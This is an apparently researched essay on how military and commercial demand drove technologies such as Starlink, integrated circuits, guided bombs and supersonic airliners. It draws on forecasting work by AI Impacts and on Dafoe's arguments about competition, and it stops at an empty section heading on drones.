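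Outside customers have seen less of the benefit. Falcon 9's list price was $62 million in 2018 and is now $74 million, which is slightly lower after inflation. No rival can match SpaceX's launch rate, so the company has little reason to charge less. SpaceX hasn't made much profit from launches either. Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026) reports that the launch business took in about $4.1 billion in 2025 and lost money, while SpaceX was also paying to develop Starship.

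### Starlink in the war in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Starlink was still a small business with about 145,000 customers and 2,000 satellites. The first terminals reached Ukraine within days. Ukrainian forces have since used the service to communicate and control drones, and hospitals and schools use it too (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). Ukraine could not have built such a network in wartime, but investors had already paid for it because they expected to sell broadband.

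Russia also obtained terminals despite American sanctions and mounted some on attack drones. This is the drawback of mass-market technology that Scheffran identified, but the owner of a satellite network, unlike the seller of a drone motor or a microchip, can refuse service after the sale. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a list of approved terminals and cut off the rest. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister called the result a catastrophe for Russia, but officers at the front were less sure. The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* quotes one commander who said assaults had slowed, another who had noticed no difference, and a drone operator who expected the benefit to last only a few weeks.

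That October, Ukraine itself became subject to this control. During the night of 13 October, its terminals began to lose their connection on fast-moving drones, including interceptors used against Russian drones. Many of the terminals were on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which has extra security but sends much of its data through the same satellites. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the White House had instructed the Pentagon to limit the service, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). The White House called it a technical malfunction, and a senior official denied that President Trump had asked for the limits. Service returned the next day, but only at speeds up to 160 kilometres an hour. Full service, at more than 400 kilometres an hour, resumed on 24 October, according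 to Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

In mid-November President Zelensky reported that a speed limit of 161 kilometres an hour was back in force over the front and Russian-occupied territory. SpaceX denied that anything had changed. Musk had said in October that the American government owned and controlled Starshield and set any limits on it, but Zelensky's team believed that SpaceX had imposed the new ones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Ukraine depends on a service that a foreign company or government can slow down overnight, so it has less control over that service than an army has over when to fire missiles it has bought.

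### Military orders for commercial satellites

The American armed forces are now buying SpaceX's satellites as well as its launches. In late May 2026 the US Space Force awarded the company two contracts: $4.16 billion for satellites that track aircraft and other airborne targets, and $2.29 billion for a network to carry military data. SatNews' *Space Force Grants SpaceX Architectural Design Authority* (2026) reports that the Space Force gave SpaceX authority over that network's design in September. America's spy-satellite agency has more than 200 satellites in low orbit and has worked with SpaceX on a network of imaging satellites.

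SpaceX's selling point is speed. Officials had thought a working system for tracking aircraft from space might take until 2030. According to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *How SpaceX Became Embedded in America's War Machine*, SpaceX proposed a much faster schedule based largely on things it already made, and the government then issued a request that closely matched what the company could offer. This is spin-on at a very large scale, although the satellites are launched on rockets that government contracts helped to create.

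In July the Space Force ordered 18 Falcon 9 launches for $1.6 billion, which brought SpaceX's Pentagon contracts for the year to at least $7 billion, according to Samaa TV's *SpaceX gets $1.6bn US Space Force order for 18 Falcon 9 launches*. That is about $89 million a launch, a fifth more than the list price. Military missions often have extra requirements, which may explain the difference, but the Space Force also had few alternatives. United Launch Alliance was investigating a faulty booster separation system, and Blue Origin had grounded its New Glenn rocket until at least the end of the year after one exploded on the launch pad. Some members of Congress worry that the Pentagon relies too heavily on SpaceX.

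Governments still account for a minority of SpaceX's business. The American government, its largest customer, paid it around $4 billion in 2025, a little over a fifth of the $18.7 billion in revenue that Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026) reports. But Starlink's revenue from companies and governments grew 91% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 69% for the satellite internet business as a whole. *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* (Keith, 2026) reports that SpaceX expects revenue from companies and governments eventually to exceed revenue from households.

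## Integrated circuits: from missile guidance to consumer goods

Integrated circuits, or chips, sold to armed forces first and to households afterwards, the reverse of Starlink. In 1962 the US government bought every chip that American firms shipped, mainly to guide missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 it was spending nearly thirty times as much on chips, but other customers together were spending more than the government.

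An electronic circuit needs transistors, which switch or amplify a current, and simpler parts such as resistors. In the 1950s factories made these parts separately and workers wired them together. Some missile and space systems had nearly a quarter of a million parts, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965), and every connection was another place the system could fail. A chip puts the parts and their connections into one piece of silicon, which makes the circuit smaller and leaves fewer joints to break.

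The first chips were bad value for most buyers. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, they were slow, replaced only a handful of parts and cost many times as much as the separate transistors. IBM, the largest private customer for semiconductors in 1960, decided not to use them in its new 360 series of computers. Armed forces had more reason to pay. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) cites a 1952 study that found 60% of the US Navy's electronic equipment working badly because of faulty vacuum tubes, the fragile glass devices that transistors replaced. By the late 1950s, military customers paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers.

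### The government's share

Slomovic gives these figures for American shipments, in millions of dollars. The column for other buyers is the total minus the federal figure.

| Year | Total | Federal government | Other buyers | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
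| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Federal purchases of integrated circuits rose every year and doubled between 1965 and 1968. The government's share fell only because other buyers' purchases grew much faster, from $1 million to $197 million in five years.

The shares are less certain than the totals. The federal figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates, and Electronics World put the military share for 1964 at about 65%, compared with 85% in the table. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since the table counts NASA as a federal buyer and the magazine referred only to "the military market". The magazine may also have averaged the answers of firms of very different sizes, some of which sold 90% of their chips to the military and others 90% to industry. But definitions can't explain everything, because a table in Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development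 of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) puts the whole government's share at only 55% in 1965. In all the sources, the share was very high at first and fell quickly.

### What Apollo needed

Two projects accounted for much of the early federal demand. The first was the computer that steered the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back. In 1961 computers filled rooms, weighed tons and ran for only hours between failures, according to EEJournal's *The First ICs on the Moon* (2024). The later version of Apollo's computer took up one cubic foot and weighed 58 pounds.

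Eldon Hall led the design of the Apollo computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1959 his laboratory had ordered 64 chips from Texas Instruments for a missile computer, at $1,000 each. Texas Instruments made them by hand and did not deliver until late 1962. While still waiting for them, the laboratory ordered 100 chips for Apollo from Fairchild on 27 February 1962, at $43.50 each, and these arrived within days. In April it ordered 200 more at $29.10 each, a third less, and five weeks later another thousand. Hall recommended building the whole computer from chips, and NASA agreed that December.

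Few civilian customers would have paid even $43.50 a chip. At that price, the roughly 4,100 chips in the first version of the computer would have cost about $178,000.

Hall used a single type of chip for all the computer's logic, a NOR gate, which gives a signal only when none of its inputs has one. Engineers can build any logical operation by connecting enough of these gates. This took a few more chips than a mixture of types would have, but it let the project buy one simple part in bulk from competing suppliers and learn a great deal about how it failed. *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* (Hall, 1965) reports that the engineers put every chip in a delivery through a set of stress tests and tested a sample to destruction. They could reject a whole delivery if it had too many failures, or a kind of failure that the tests might miss in other chips. They also told the manufacturers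 what had gone wrong.

Several manufacturers struggled to supply the chips. *Integrated Circuits in the Apollo Guidance Computer*, Hall's notes on the original purchase orders, records that Motorola delivered late and that the laboratory cancelled one Texas Instruments order in November 1963 because the chips never came. Statisticians calculated that the computer would fail too often. The doubts faded only after machines had run for long periods without trouble, and none failed during an Apollo mission.

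The project eventually bought more than 200,000 single gates, at $20 to $30 each, and more than 800,000 double gates for the later version. At one point it used 40% of all the chips made in the United States.

### What Minuteman needed

By 1965 the Minuteman II nuclear missile program had become an even larger customer. The air force kept the missile ready to launch at a minute's notice, so its guidance system ran day and night for years. A lighter computer let the missile fly further, and a more capable one made it more accurate. The computer in the first Minuteman had 1,521 transistors, 6,282 diodes and 5,094 resistors. According to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024), the Minuteman II's computer used 22 kinds of chip that Texas Instruments designed for the project, and an engineer could hold it in his hands.

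Electronics World reports that the contractor bought $16 million worth of chips for Minuteman II in 1965. That was about a fifth of all American shipments that year.

Texas Instruments also offered the Minuteman chips to the public, but a flip-flop, which stores a single bit, cost $55, and the chips sold less well than the company's general-purpose ones. Civilian customers therefore gained less from the missile's chips than from what manufacturers learned by making them. Slomovic finds that most suppliers used their experience of military production to design different chips for commercial buyers.

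The cost of integrated circuits fell by 20 to 30% with each doubling of total output, an experience curve at least as steep as Wright's for aircraft. At 25% per doubling, cutting a cost of $43.50 to $1 takes about thirteen doublings, as from the thousandth chip to roughly the eight-millionth. Apollo's orders for over a million gates would alone have covered about ten of these doublings. This is only a rough guide, because the chips changed along the way and a manufacturer's price can fall faster than its costs.

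By late 1965 Fairchild was selling a simple double gate for 99 cents. Electronics World calculated that the four transistors and six resistors the gate replaced would cost $1.50, or about $6 once wired and packaged. A chip was now the cheaper choice even for a buyer who didn't care about weight. Hearing aid makers were the most important users in consumer goods, and RCA was buying about half a million dollars' worth of chips for one range of computers. Radio and television makers were slower to switch because the size of a set depended on its loudspeaker or picture tube, so smaller circuits were little help.

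### Orders worked better than research grants

The armed forces had funded attempts to invent something like the chip, but had mostly backed the wrong ideas. The navy spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Project Tinkertoy, which assembled miniature circuits automatically. It worked, but new ways of making transistors had made it obsolete by the time it ended. The army spent $26 million on small standard modules. The air force's molecular electronics programme aimed to make solid blocks of material that would do the work of whole circuits without containing recognisable parts. According to Slomovic, the integrated circuit fitted none of these programmes.

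Jack Kilby built the first working integrated circuit by hand in a Texas Instruments laboratory in 1958, without government money. Fairchild, also a private firm, had the planar process, which made mass production possible. Workers grow a layer of glassy oxide on a flat silicon wafer, use light and a patterned mask to mark out tiny areas, and etch away the oxide there. They then heat the wafer in a gas that changes the electrical properties of the exposed silicon. After repeating these steps for each kind of region, they deposit a thin film of metal and etch it into wires. One wafer yields hundreds of identical circuits. Fairchild first used the process for transistors, and in 1959 Robert Noyce, one of the firm's founders, realised that the process could make and connect all the parts of a circuit.

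A 1977 MIT study concluded that hardly any major semiconductor innovation had come directly from defence-sponsored research. But military demand still influenced private inventors. Texas Instruments knew that the armed forces wanted smaller electronics and would pay for them. Mowery compares the prospect of a large contract to a prize. With a prize, the customer doesn't need to know in advance which idea will win.

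Military procurement also reached different companies than research funding did. In 1959 new firms, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received only 22% of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63% of the industry's sales. The military was willing to buy from firms that had never supplied it before. It also required that a second company be able to make each chip, so manufacturers had to share designs and production methods with competitors.

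The distinction between buying products and funding research is not always clear. In 1956 the army put $14 million into better ways of making transistors, and after Kilby's demonstration the air force gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop his idea. This money helped firms manufacture things that already existed. European governments put a larger share of their money into research, much of it in public laboratories, and Mowery links this to Europe's weaker commercial results. But these governments also bought far fewer missiles and spacecraft, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how they spent the money.

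EEJournal suggests that without Apollo the chip might have taken up to ten years longer to become a mainstream product. That guess seems rather high. Texas Instruments had the commercial market in mind from the start, and a new firm, Scientific Data Systems, shipped a commercial computer with chips in 1964, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Someone would probably have found a civilian use worth $20 a chip before 1970. The government contributed by buying in bulk at that price several years earlier.

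### How commercial chips overtook military ones

Within a few years, Fairchild lost interest in the logic chip it made for Apollo because it had better chips to sell. NASA still needed the old chip and bought most of its supply from Philco. The same difficulty later affected the whole military market. Weapons can stay in service for decades and need identical spare parts throughout, while chipmakers want to replace their products every few years. Military chips also had to survive heat, cold and radiation and pass elaborate tests, and orders for them were hard to predict.

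Manufacturers could turn this work down once they had other customers. The government bought 48% of American semiconductors in 1960 and 6% in 1973. By the 1970s, chips made to military specifications were often slower than commercial ones, although they tolerated harsher conditions.

The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, which ran through the 1980s. It asked contractors for chips with features 1.25 micrometres wide, and then 0.5. The programme was originally budgeted at about $200 million but cost nearly $900 million. Even allowing for inflation, that is more than twice what the government spent on chips from 1962 to 1965, when it was creating the market.

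Opinions of the results differ. Slomovic, writing in 1988, says the programme met its first technical goals. Mowery says it failed to meet its objectives, and Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, finds no major advances, although he credits it with encouraging chipmakers to plan their research further ahead. Much of the disagreement disappears if making the chips is considered separately from using them. The contractors delivered faster chips, but by 1988 only one system, the electronics of the F-111D aircraft, was receiving them. Managers of other weapons didn't want to risk their budgets and schedules on an expensive, untried part.

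Minuteman's managers had taken that risk because they needed a smaller computer and had no alternative. VHSIC, by contrast, funded chips before finding uses for them. It also restricted commercial sales to keep the technology from the Soviet Union, which prevented the high-volume production that might have made the chips cheap. In 1988 Intel, which had refused to take part, was about to introduce a commercial processor with over a million transistors. The Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1992), a Pentagon committee, said that VHSIC had absorbed almost all the department's money for silicon research, and that most of that research stopped when the programme ended.

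Armed forces increasingly bought civilian designs, and by the mid-1990s electronics technology passed largely from civilian to military use, reversing the earlier pattern. In the 1991 Gulf War, American troops used thousands of commercial satellite-navigation receivers because they had too few military ones. In 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, told the services to use commercial standards wherever they could and to seek permission for military ones.

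This saved money but left the Pentagon dependent on decisions it couldn't control. In 2004 it signed a ten-year contract with IBM to make sensitive chips in a secure factory. IBM later sold its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, which announced in 2018 that it would stop developing the most advanced chips. The Pentagon then had no guaranteed supply of them, Blessing reports, and in 2024 it awarded Intel $3 billion to provide one.

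### From steady chips to guided bombs

Integrated circuits improved without sudden jumps. The number of components on a chip doubled every year or two for decades, a regularity known as Moore's law. At that rate, even a tenfold jump would have put chips less than seven years ahead of the trend. Prices also fell steadily, and civilian uses arrived one after another as each became affordable.

Guided weapons look like a better candidate for a sudden change. The usual measure of a bomb's accuracy is its circular error probable, the radius around the aiming point within which half the bombs land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions, the chance of landing within a distance r of the aiming point is:

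P = 1 − 2^(−(r/C)²)

C is the circular error probable. When C is much larger than r, halving C makes a hit about four times as likely. The table applies the formula to a target 40 feet across, so r is 20 feet. The accuracy figures for unguided bombs come from the air force historian Richard Hallion. The figure for laser-guided bombs, from the military historian Max Boot, is an average miss distance, which is close enough to C for this purpose.

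| American bombs | Typical miss in feet | Bombs needed per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War, unguided | 3,300 | 39,000 |
| Korea, unguided | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| Vietnam, unguided | 400 | 580 |
| Vietnam, laser-guided, 1972–73 | 23 | 2.5 |
| Gulf War, unguided, 1991 | 200 | 145 |

The best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. American aircraft flew 871 sorties against it between 1965 and 1968 and lost 11 planes, but the bridge stayed up. In May 1972, 14 aircraft carrying mostly laser-guided bombs brought down part of it in one attack without losing a plane. According to Boot, 48% of the laser-guided bombs dropped around Hanoi and Haiphong hit their targets directly, compared with 5.5% of the unguided bombs dropped there a few years earlier.

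Between the Second World War and Vietnam, the distance by which unguided bombs typically missed their targets shrank by about 8% a year. At that rate, the laser-guided bomb was about 34 years ahead of the trend. On the slower trend from Korea to the Gulf War, about 4% a year, it was about 71 years ahead. Both figures exceed the ten years AI Impacts requires for a jump, but neither counts as a large jump. Both are rough, since they rely on one typical figure per war and leave out earlier guided weapons, such as the German radio-guided bomb that sank the Italian battleship *Roma* in 1943.

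This jump owed more to the laser, invented in 1960, than to better chips. Texas Instruments designed the laser-guided bomb in the mid-1960s as a kit that fitted onto an ordinary bomb. An airman pointed a laser at the target, and a detector in the bomb's nose, divided into quarters, compared how much reflected light fell on each. The fins then steered the bomb towards the brighter side. This guidance took very little computing, so the case resembles the superconductors of 1986 more than a slow improvement that finally passed a threshold.

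Laser-guided bombs had been in use for over twenty years by 1991, when they seemed new to television audiences watching Pentagon film of bombs flying into chosen buildings in Iraq. The Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov had warned in 1984 that accurate conventional weapons were approaching the effectiveness of nuclear ones. The Pentagon's films also gave a misleading picture of the war, because only about 8% of the bombs and missiles that American forces used were guided. The F-117 stealth aircraft dropped only guided bombs, and the Pentagon and its contractors said 80% of them had hit. In 1997 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, put the figure between 41% and 60%.

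Cheap electronics mattered more for the next type of guided bomb, which steered by satellite signals. Laser guidance fails in cloud and smoke, and someone has to keep the beam on the target. Satellite guidance avoids both problems, but each bomb needs a small receiver and computer cheap enough to use only once. The American version, first used in combat in 1999, was another kit for ordinary bombs. Its makers used commercial parts and methods, and it cost around $20,000, about half what the air force had expected. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, roughly two thirds of the bombs and missiles that American and allied aircraft used were guided.

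## Supersonic airliners: a technology that both buyers gave up

In 1960 air forces were paying for supersonic bombers, and airlines expected to replace their jets with supersonic aircraft two or three times as fast. By the mid-1970s almost nobody was paying for more speed, and airliners today fly no faster than those of 1960. Demand from both military and commercial buyers therefore did not make progress unavoidable.

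### Speed records from 1947 to 1976

In October 1947 the American test pilot Chuck Yeager became the first person known to have flown faster than sound in level flight, at about 700 miles an hour. His rocket plane, the X-1, started from under a bomber already in the air, so it could not hold the official speed record, which is for aircraft that take off under their own power. These are some of the aircraft that did hold it:

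| Aircraft | Year | Miles per hour | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Skystreak | 1947 | 651 | US Navy |
| F-100C Super Sabre | 1955 | 822 | US Air Force |
| Fairey Delta 2 | 1956 | 1,132 | British government |
| F-104A Starfighter | 1958 | 1,404 | US Air Force |
| Ye-166 | 1962 | 1,666 | Soviet government |
| YF-12A | 1965 | 2,070 | US Air Force |
| SR-71A Blackbird | 1976 | 2,193 | US Air Force |

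AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump since 1903 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Records had risen by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, added 310, which put it 19 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calculates that the record rose by 129 miles an hour a year from then until 1965, but that figure appears to include the jump. After the Fairey flight, the record rose by about 103 miles an hour a year, more than six times the old rate.

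The airspeed record rose by only 123 miles an hour in the eleven years after 1965, and nobody has broken the record the Blackbird set in July 1976. If it had kept rising at the earlier rate of 16 miles an hour each year, it would now be about 3,000 miles an hour.

Aircraft had not reached a physical limit. In 1967 the X-15, another rocket plane launched from under a bomber, flew at 4,520 miles an hour. A forecaster looking at the graph in 1965 would have seen the steepest progress in the history of flight, but the most important customer for fast aircraft had withdrawn in 1961.

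### Why air forces stopped paying for speed

Speed helps a bomber mainly by reducing the time it spends in range of the defences. A bomber flying straight over a missile battery with a range of 25 miles is exposed for more than five minutes at 560 miles an hour, but for a minute and a half at 2,000. The B-70 Valkyrie, which the US Air Force ordered from North American Aviation in 1957, was to fly at about 2,000 miles an hour and at over 70,000 feet, where fighters could hardly reach it.

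In May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at around 70,000 feet. The B-70 bomber would have been nearly four times as fast as the U-2, but it was much larger, showed up clearly on radar and could not turn sharply at full speed. It also competed with the new intercontinental missiles, which could reach their targets in about half an hour and which no defence could stop. In March 1961 President Kennedy ended the plan to put the B-70 into service. North American built two research aircraft, the XB-70s, for about $1.5 billion. One crashed in 1966 after a mid-air collision.

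It is hard to say how vulnerable the B-70 would have been. The Blackbird flew faster for more than twenty years and enemy fire never brought one down, although it did not fly over the Soviet Union. But the Blackbird was a spy plane, and Lockheed built only about 50 in all versions. A bomber force needed hundreds of aircraft, and each had to be worth more than the missiles the same money would buy.

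American bombers switched to flying low, under the radar, where the air is thick and supersonic flight burns far more fuel. Later the air force paid for stealth, and its B-2 bomber flies slower than sound. Fighters stayed supersonic but stopped getting faster. The F-22, which entered service in 2005, has roughly the same top speed as the F-104 of the 1950s.

Alach (2008) argues in *Slowing Military Change* that military technology in general had slowed down. The F-86 fighter went from concept to service in five years, while the F-22 took 24 from its first requirements, and Alach says that each new generation of equipment improved less on the one before. One cause he lists is a shift towards qualities that are harder to measure than speed. That weakens his case somewhat, since an air force that buys stealth instead of speed may still be getting better aircraft. But the shift still meant that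 the military was spending its money on things other than supersonic flight.

### Concorde and its American rival

Supersonic airliners drew much from the military work. Concorde's engine was developed from the one in Britain's Vulcan bomber, and engineers rebuilt one of the two Fairey Delta 2s to test the shape of Concorde's wing. Britain and France agreed to build the airliner together in November 1962. In June 1963, Pan American took options on six, and Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport the next day. Boeing won the contract with a design to carry up to 300 passengers at 1,800 miles an hour. Because the manufacturers would not pay most of the development cost, the US government did.

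Supersonic flight used a lot of fuel. An aircraft in level flight needs thrust equal to its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. That ratio was about 17 for a Boeing 747 and about 7 for Concorde at twice the speed of sound, so Concorde needed more than twice as much thrust for each tonne of weight. Its engines were very efficient at high speed, which made up some of the difference, but it still flew only about 16 passenger-miles per gallon, compared with about 46 for the 747. Fuel made up more than half of Concorde's maximum take-off weight, and passengers and luggage about 6%.

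On a flight from London to New York, each Concorde passenger used about 140 gallons more fuel than a passenger on a 747. American airlines paid about 12 cents a gallon in 1973, so the extra fuel cost $17. By 1980, after two oil crises, the price was nearly 90 cents a gallon and the extra fuel cost over $120.

The engines were also loud. The sound power of a jet rises with roughly the eighth power of its exhaust speed, so a 50% faster exhaust makes about 26 times as much sound. Ordinary airliners were moving to engines with large fans, which are quieter and save fuel because they push more air more slowly. But a large fan causes too much drag at twice the speed of sound.

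Sonic booms were a worse problem. An aircraft's pressure waves spread at the speed of sound, and if the aircraft outruns them, they pile up into a shock wave that trails behind it in a cone. People on the ground hear a bang when the cone passes. This happens along the whole route, not only when the aircraft first breaks the sound barrier, and from 50,000 feet the boom covers a strip about 50 miles wide. The boom from one flight from New York to Los Angeles would have been heard across more than 120,000 square miles.

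In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance of sonic booms by making 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. At the end about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Opposition grew, and scientists warned that exhaust at high altitude might damage the ozone layer. A panel that President Nixon had asked to review the American project advised him to cancel it, and several leading economists argued that it would lose money. Airlines had reserved 122 of the aircraft, but Boeing had not finished one when the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding on 24 March 1971, six days after a similar vote in the House of Representatives.

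Britain and France continued to develop Concorde. In 1962 the two governments had expected development to cost about £150 million to £170 million, but it came to more than £1 billion, and inflation explains only part of the increase. Airlines had taken options on over 70 aircraft, but Pan American and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973 and most others followed. That April the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, a rule it had first proposed in 1970.

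The manufacturers built 20 Concordes and used six for testing and development. The other 14 went to the national airlines British Airways and Air France, which began supersonic passenger service in January 1976. One Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and both airlines retired the rest in 2003. British Airways had made an operating profit on Concorde for years by charging more than ordinary first-class fares, but it never had to repay the cost of development.

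The manufacturers built too few Concordes for the experience curve to help much. They made 16 of the production version, including two they kept for testing. That makes four doublings, so if cost fell by Wright's 20% with each doubling, the last would have cost about 41% as much as the first. Boeing had built more than 1,300 747s by 2003, or over ten doublings, which at the same rate would bring the cost down to about 10%.

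A cheaper, slightly slower version might have kept progress going. In 2001 Boeing tried to sell one, the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound and 15 to 20% faster than other airliners. Airlines preferred to save fuel, and in 2002 Boeing turned to the more economical aircraft that became the 787. In *Slowdown*, Ammous (2017) argues that progress in aviation has not only stagnated but reversed, because aircraft can no longer match the old records and commercial flights take longer than before. He is right about speed, but new airliners in 2014 burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-mile than those of 1968. ManufacturersImproved fuel economy because passengers wanted cheap tickets more than short flights.

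### Was it inevitable that someone would continue?

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, has argued since his doctoral research that competition limits what societies can choose. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that technology only opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A society can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another society uses it to become richer or stronger, the first must adopt it too or lose resources and eventually its independence.

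Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms for some two centuries and kept most foreigners out. In 1853 an American naval squadron arrived with steamships and heavy guns, and within about fifteen years Japan had a new government determined to modernise. Historians dispute his claim that Japan lost firearms technology altogether, since its gunsmiths went on making old-fashioned guns, but the pressure on Japan in the 1850s is much less disputed. *Technological Change and the International System* similarly argues that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology.

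Dafoe lists the speed of transport among the properties that have improved over the long run of history. The stall in airliner speed doesn't refute him, because his claim concerns whole societies over centuries, and he adds that military competition has declined in modern times. The case fits his mechanism, in which competition rewards an advantage, better than it fits his list. An airline that used three times as much fuel per passenger had no advantage. Countries without supersonic airliners also never faced anything like the American squadron.

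This defence can explain any outcome if it judges a technology's usefulness by whether people adopted it. Avoiding that circular reasoning requires measuring the advantage separately from the outcome. This is possible for supersonic airliners because the fuel figures and the width of the sonic boom were known before most of the airlines backed out.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that steady technical trends persist partly because people expect them to. For example, the designer of the ETA10 supercomputer decided that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor, because that was the progress everyone expected. Better chips would make it four times as fast, so he used enough parallel processors to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. The forecast came true because he had designed the machine to fulfil it. It also kept him from aiming higher, since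 a more ambitious machine would have cost more and might have failed.

MacKenzie, who had earlier written a history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), says the same of missiles. Some people thought that making missiles more accurate was dangerous because it might tempt a country to strike first. But they assumed that nobody could stop the improvements, so they didn't try, and their inaction helped the improvements continue.

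Expectations about supersonic aircraft shaped many decisions in the 1960s. Airlines reserved the aircraft partly because they feared their rivals would have them, and the United States started its project because Europe had one. Boeing designed the 747 to work well as a freighter because it expected supersonic aircraft to take over the passenger business. When two large airlines lost confidence in Concorde, most of the others soon did too.

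But belief didn't make the forecast come true. MacKenzie writes that many technical predictions fail, and that the material world partly determines which ones succeed. The Soviet Union is a useful comparison because its airline did not need to make a profit and its citizens could not vote against the noise. Its Tupolev Tu-144 first flew two months before Concorde, but carried passengers for only seven months in 1977 and 1978, on 55 flights. It was unreliable and used even more fuel than Concorde. Three separate programmes had tried to build a supersonic airliner, so there were enough rivals willing to take the next step, but the claim that each step would be profitable for whoever took it proved wrong.

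### Restraint or poor returns

People sometimes give up a technology that would have paid. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

- Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, which it values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented the experiments that would have to come first.
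- Nuclear power in some countries, worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it.
- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the case of Covid-19. Ethics boards slow such research because they get more blame for harm they allow than for benefits they prevent.

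These values are very rough, and critics of geoengineering would dispute that it has one at all. The list doesn't include supersonic aircraft, but the definition is a fair test for them.

The bomber fails the test, because Kennedy gave it up for a weapon he thought better. The airlines fail it too, because they were free to fly Concorde over the oceans and all but two decided it wasn't worth having. The vote in Congress is a mixed case. Many of the project's opponents cared about noise and the ozone layer, but they were also asked to pay for an aircraft that its manufacturer wouldn't fund.

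The US ban on supersonic flight over land is the clearest case of restraint. Passengers would have benefited while everyone under the route heard the noise, and the government sided with the people on the ground. The ban came too late to cause the first failure, although airlines had expected it. It may have affected later attempts more, because it limited speed instead of noise. A company that made a quieter supersonic aircraft still couldn't have flown it at full speed across the United States, so companies had little reason to pay for the research.

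### The attempt to bring it back

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and replace it with noise limits. The order set June 2027 as the deadline for a permanent standard. Repeal would partly test whether the ban or the economics had been the main obstacle.

One way to reduce the boom is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves stay apart instead of merging. NASA's X-59, built by Lockheed Martin and first flown in October 2025, has a very long nose and an engine on top for this reason. NASA is aiming for a thump of about 75 decibels on a scale of perceived loudness, compared with about 105 for Concorde. It plans to fly the X-59 over American towns and ask residents what they heard, which would give regulators evidence for a noise limit.

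Boom Supersonic, an American company, relies on the bending of sound in the atmosphere to keep sonic booms from reaching the ground. Sound travels at about 760 miles an hour in mild air at ground level but only 660 in the cold air where airliners cruise. If an aircraft cruising there flies at up to about 760 miles an hour, or 1.15 times the local speed of sound, its shock wave therefore curves upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom's small test aircraft, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier three times on 28 January 2025 at up to 1.12 times the speed of sound, and the company reported that no boom reached the ground. An airliner flying this way could cross the United States about 35% faster than today's airliners, or somewhat faster still in favourable weather, a much smaller gain than Concorde offered over the Atlantic.

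Neither method solves the fuel problem. As of late 2026, no supersonic aircraft carries paying passengers, and Boom's planned airliner, Overture, has not flown. Rolls-Royce stopped working on an engine for Overture in 2022, and Boom decided to develop its own. Boom has announced about 130 orders and pre-orders from airlines, but the history of Concorde's options is a reason not to rely on them. Another company, Aerion, claimed $11 billion in orders for a supersonic business jet but closed in 2021 because it couldn't raise enough money to build it.

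Military funding has been modest for an airliner that will cost billions. The US Air Force agreed in 2022 to a contract worth up to $60 million. Boom has since found a more promising customer in Crusoe, which builds data centres for AI. In December 2025 Boom announced that Crusoe had ordered 29 gas turbines for about $1.25 billion. The turbines will generate electricity on the ground, using the same core as the Overture engine. If Boom can deliver them, demand for electricity will have paid for a step towards supersonic flight that neither airlines nor air forces would fund.

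## Small drones: consumer parts and the war in Ukraine

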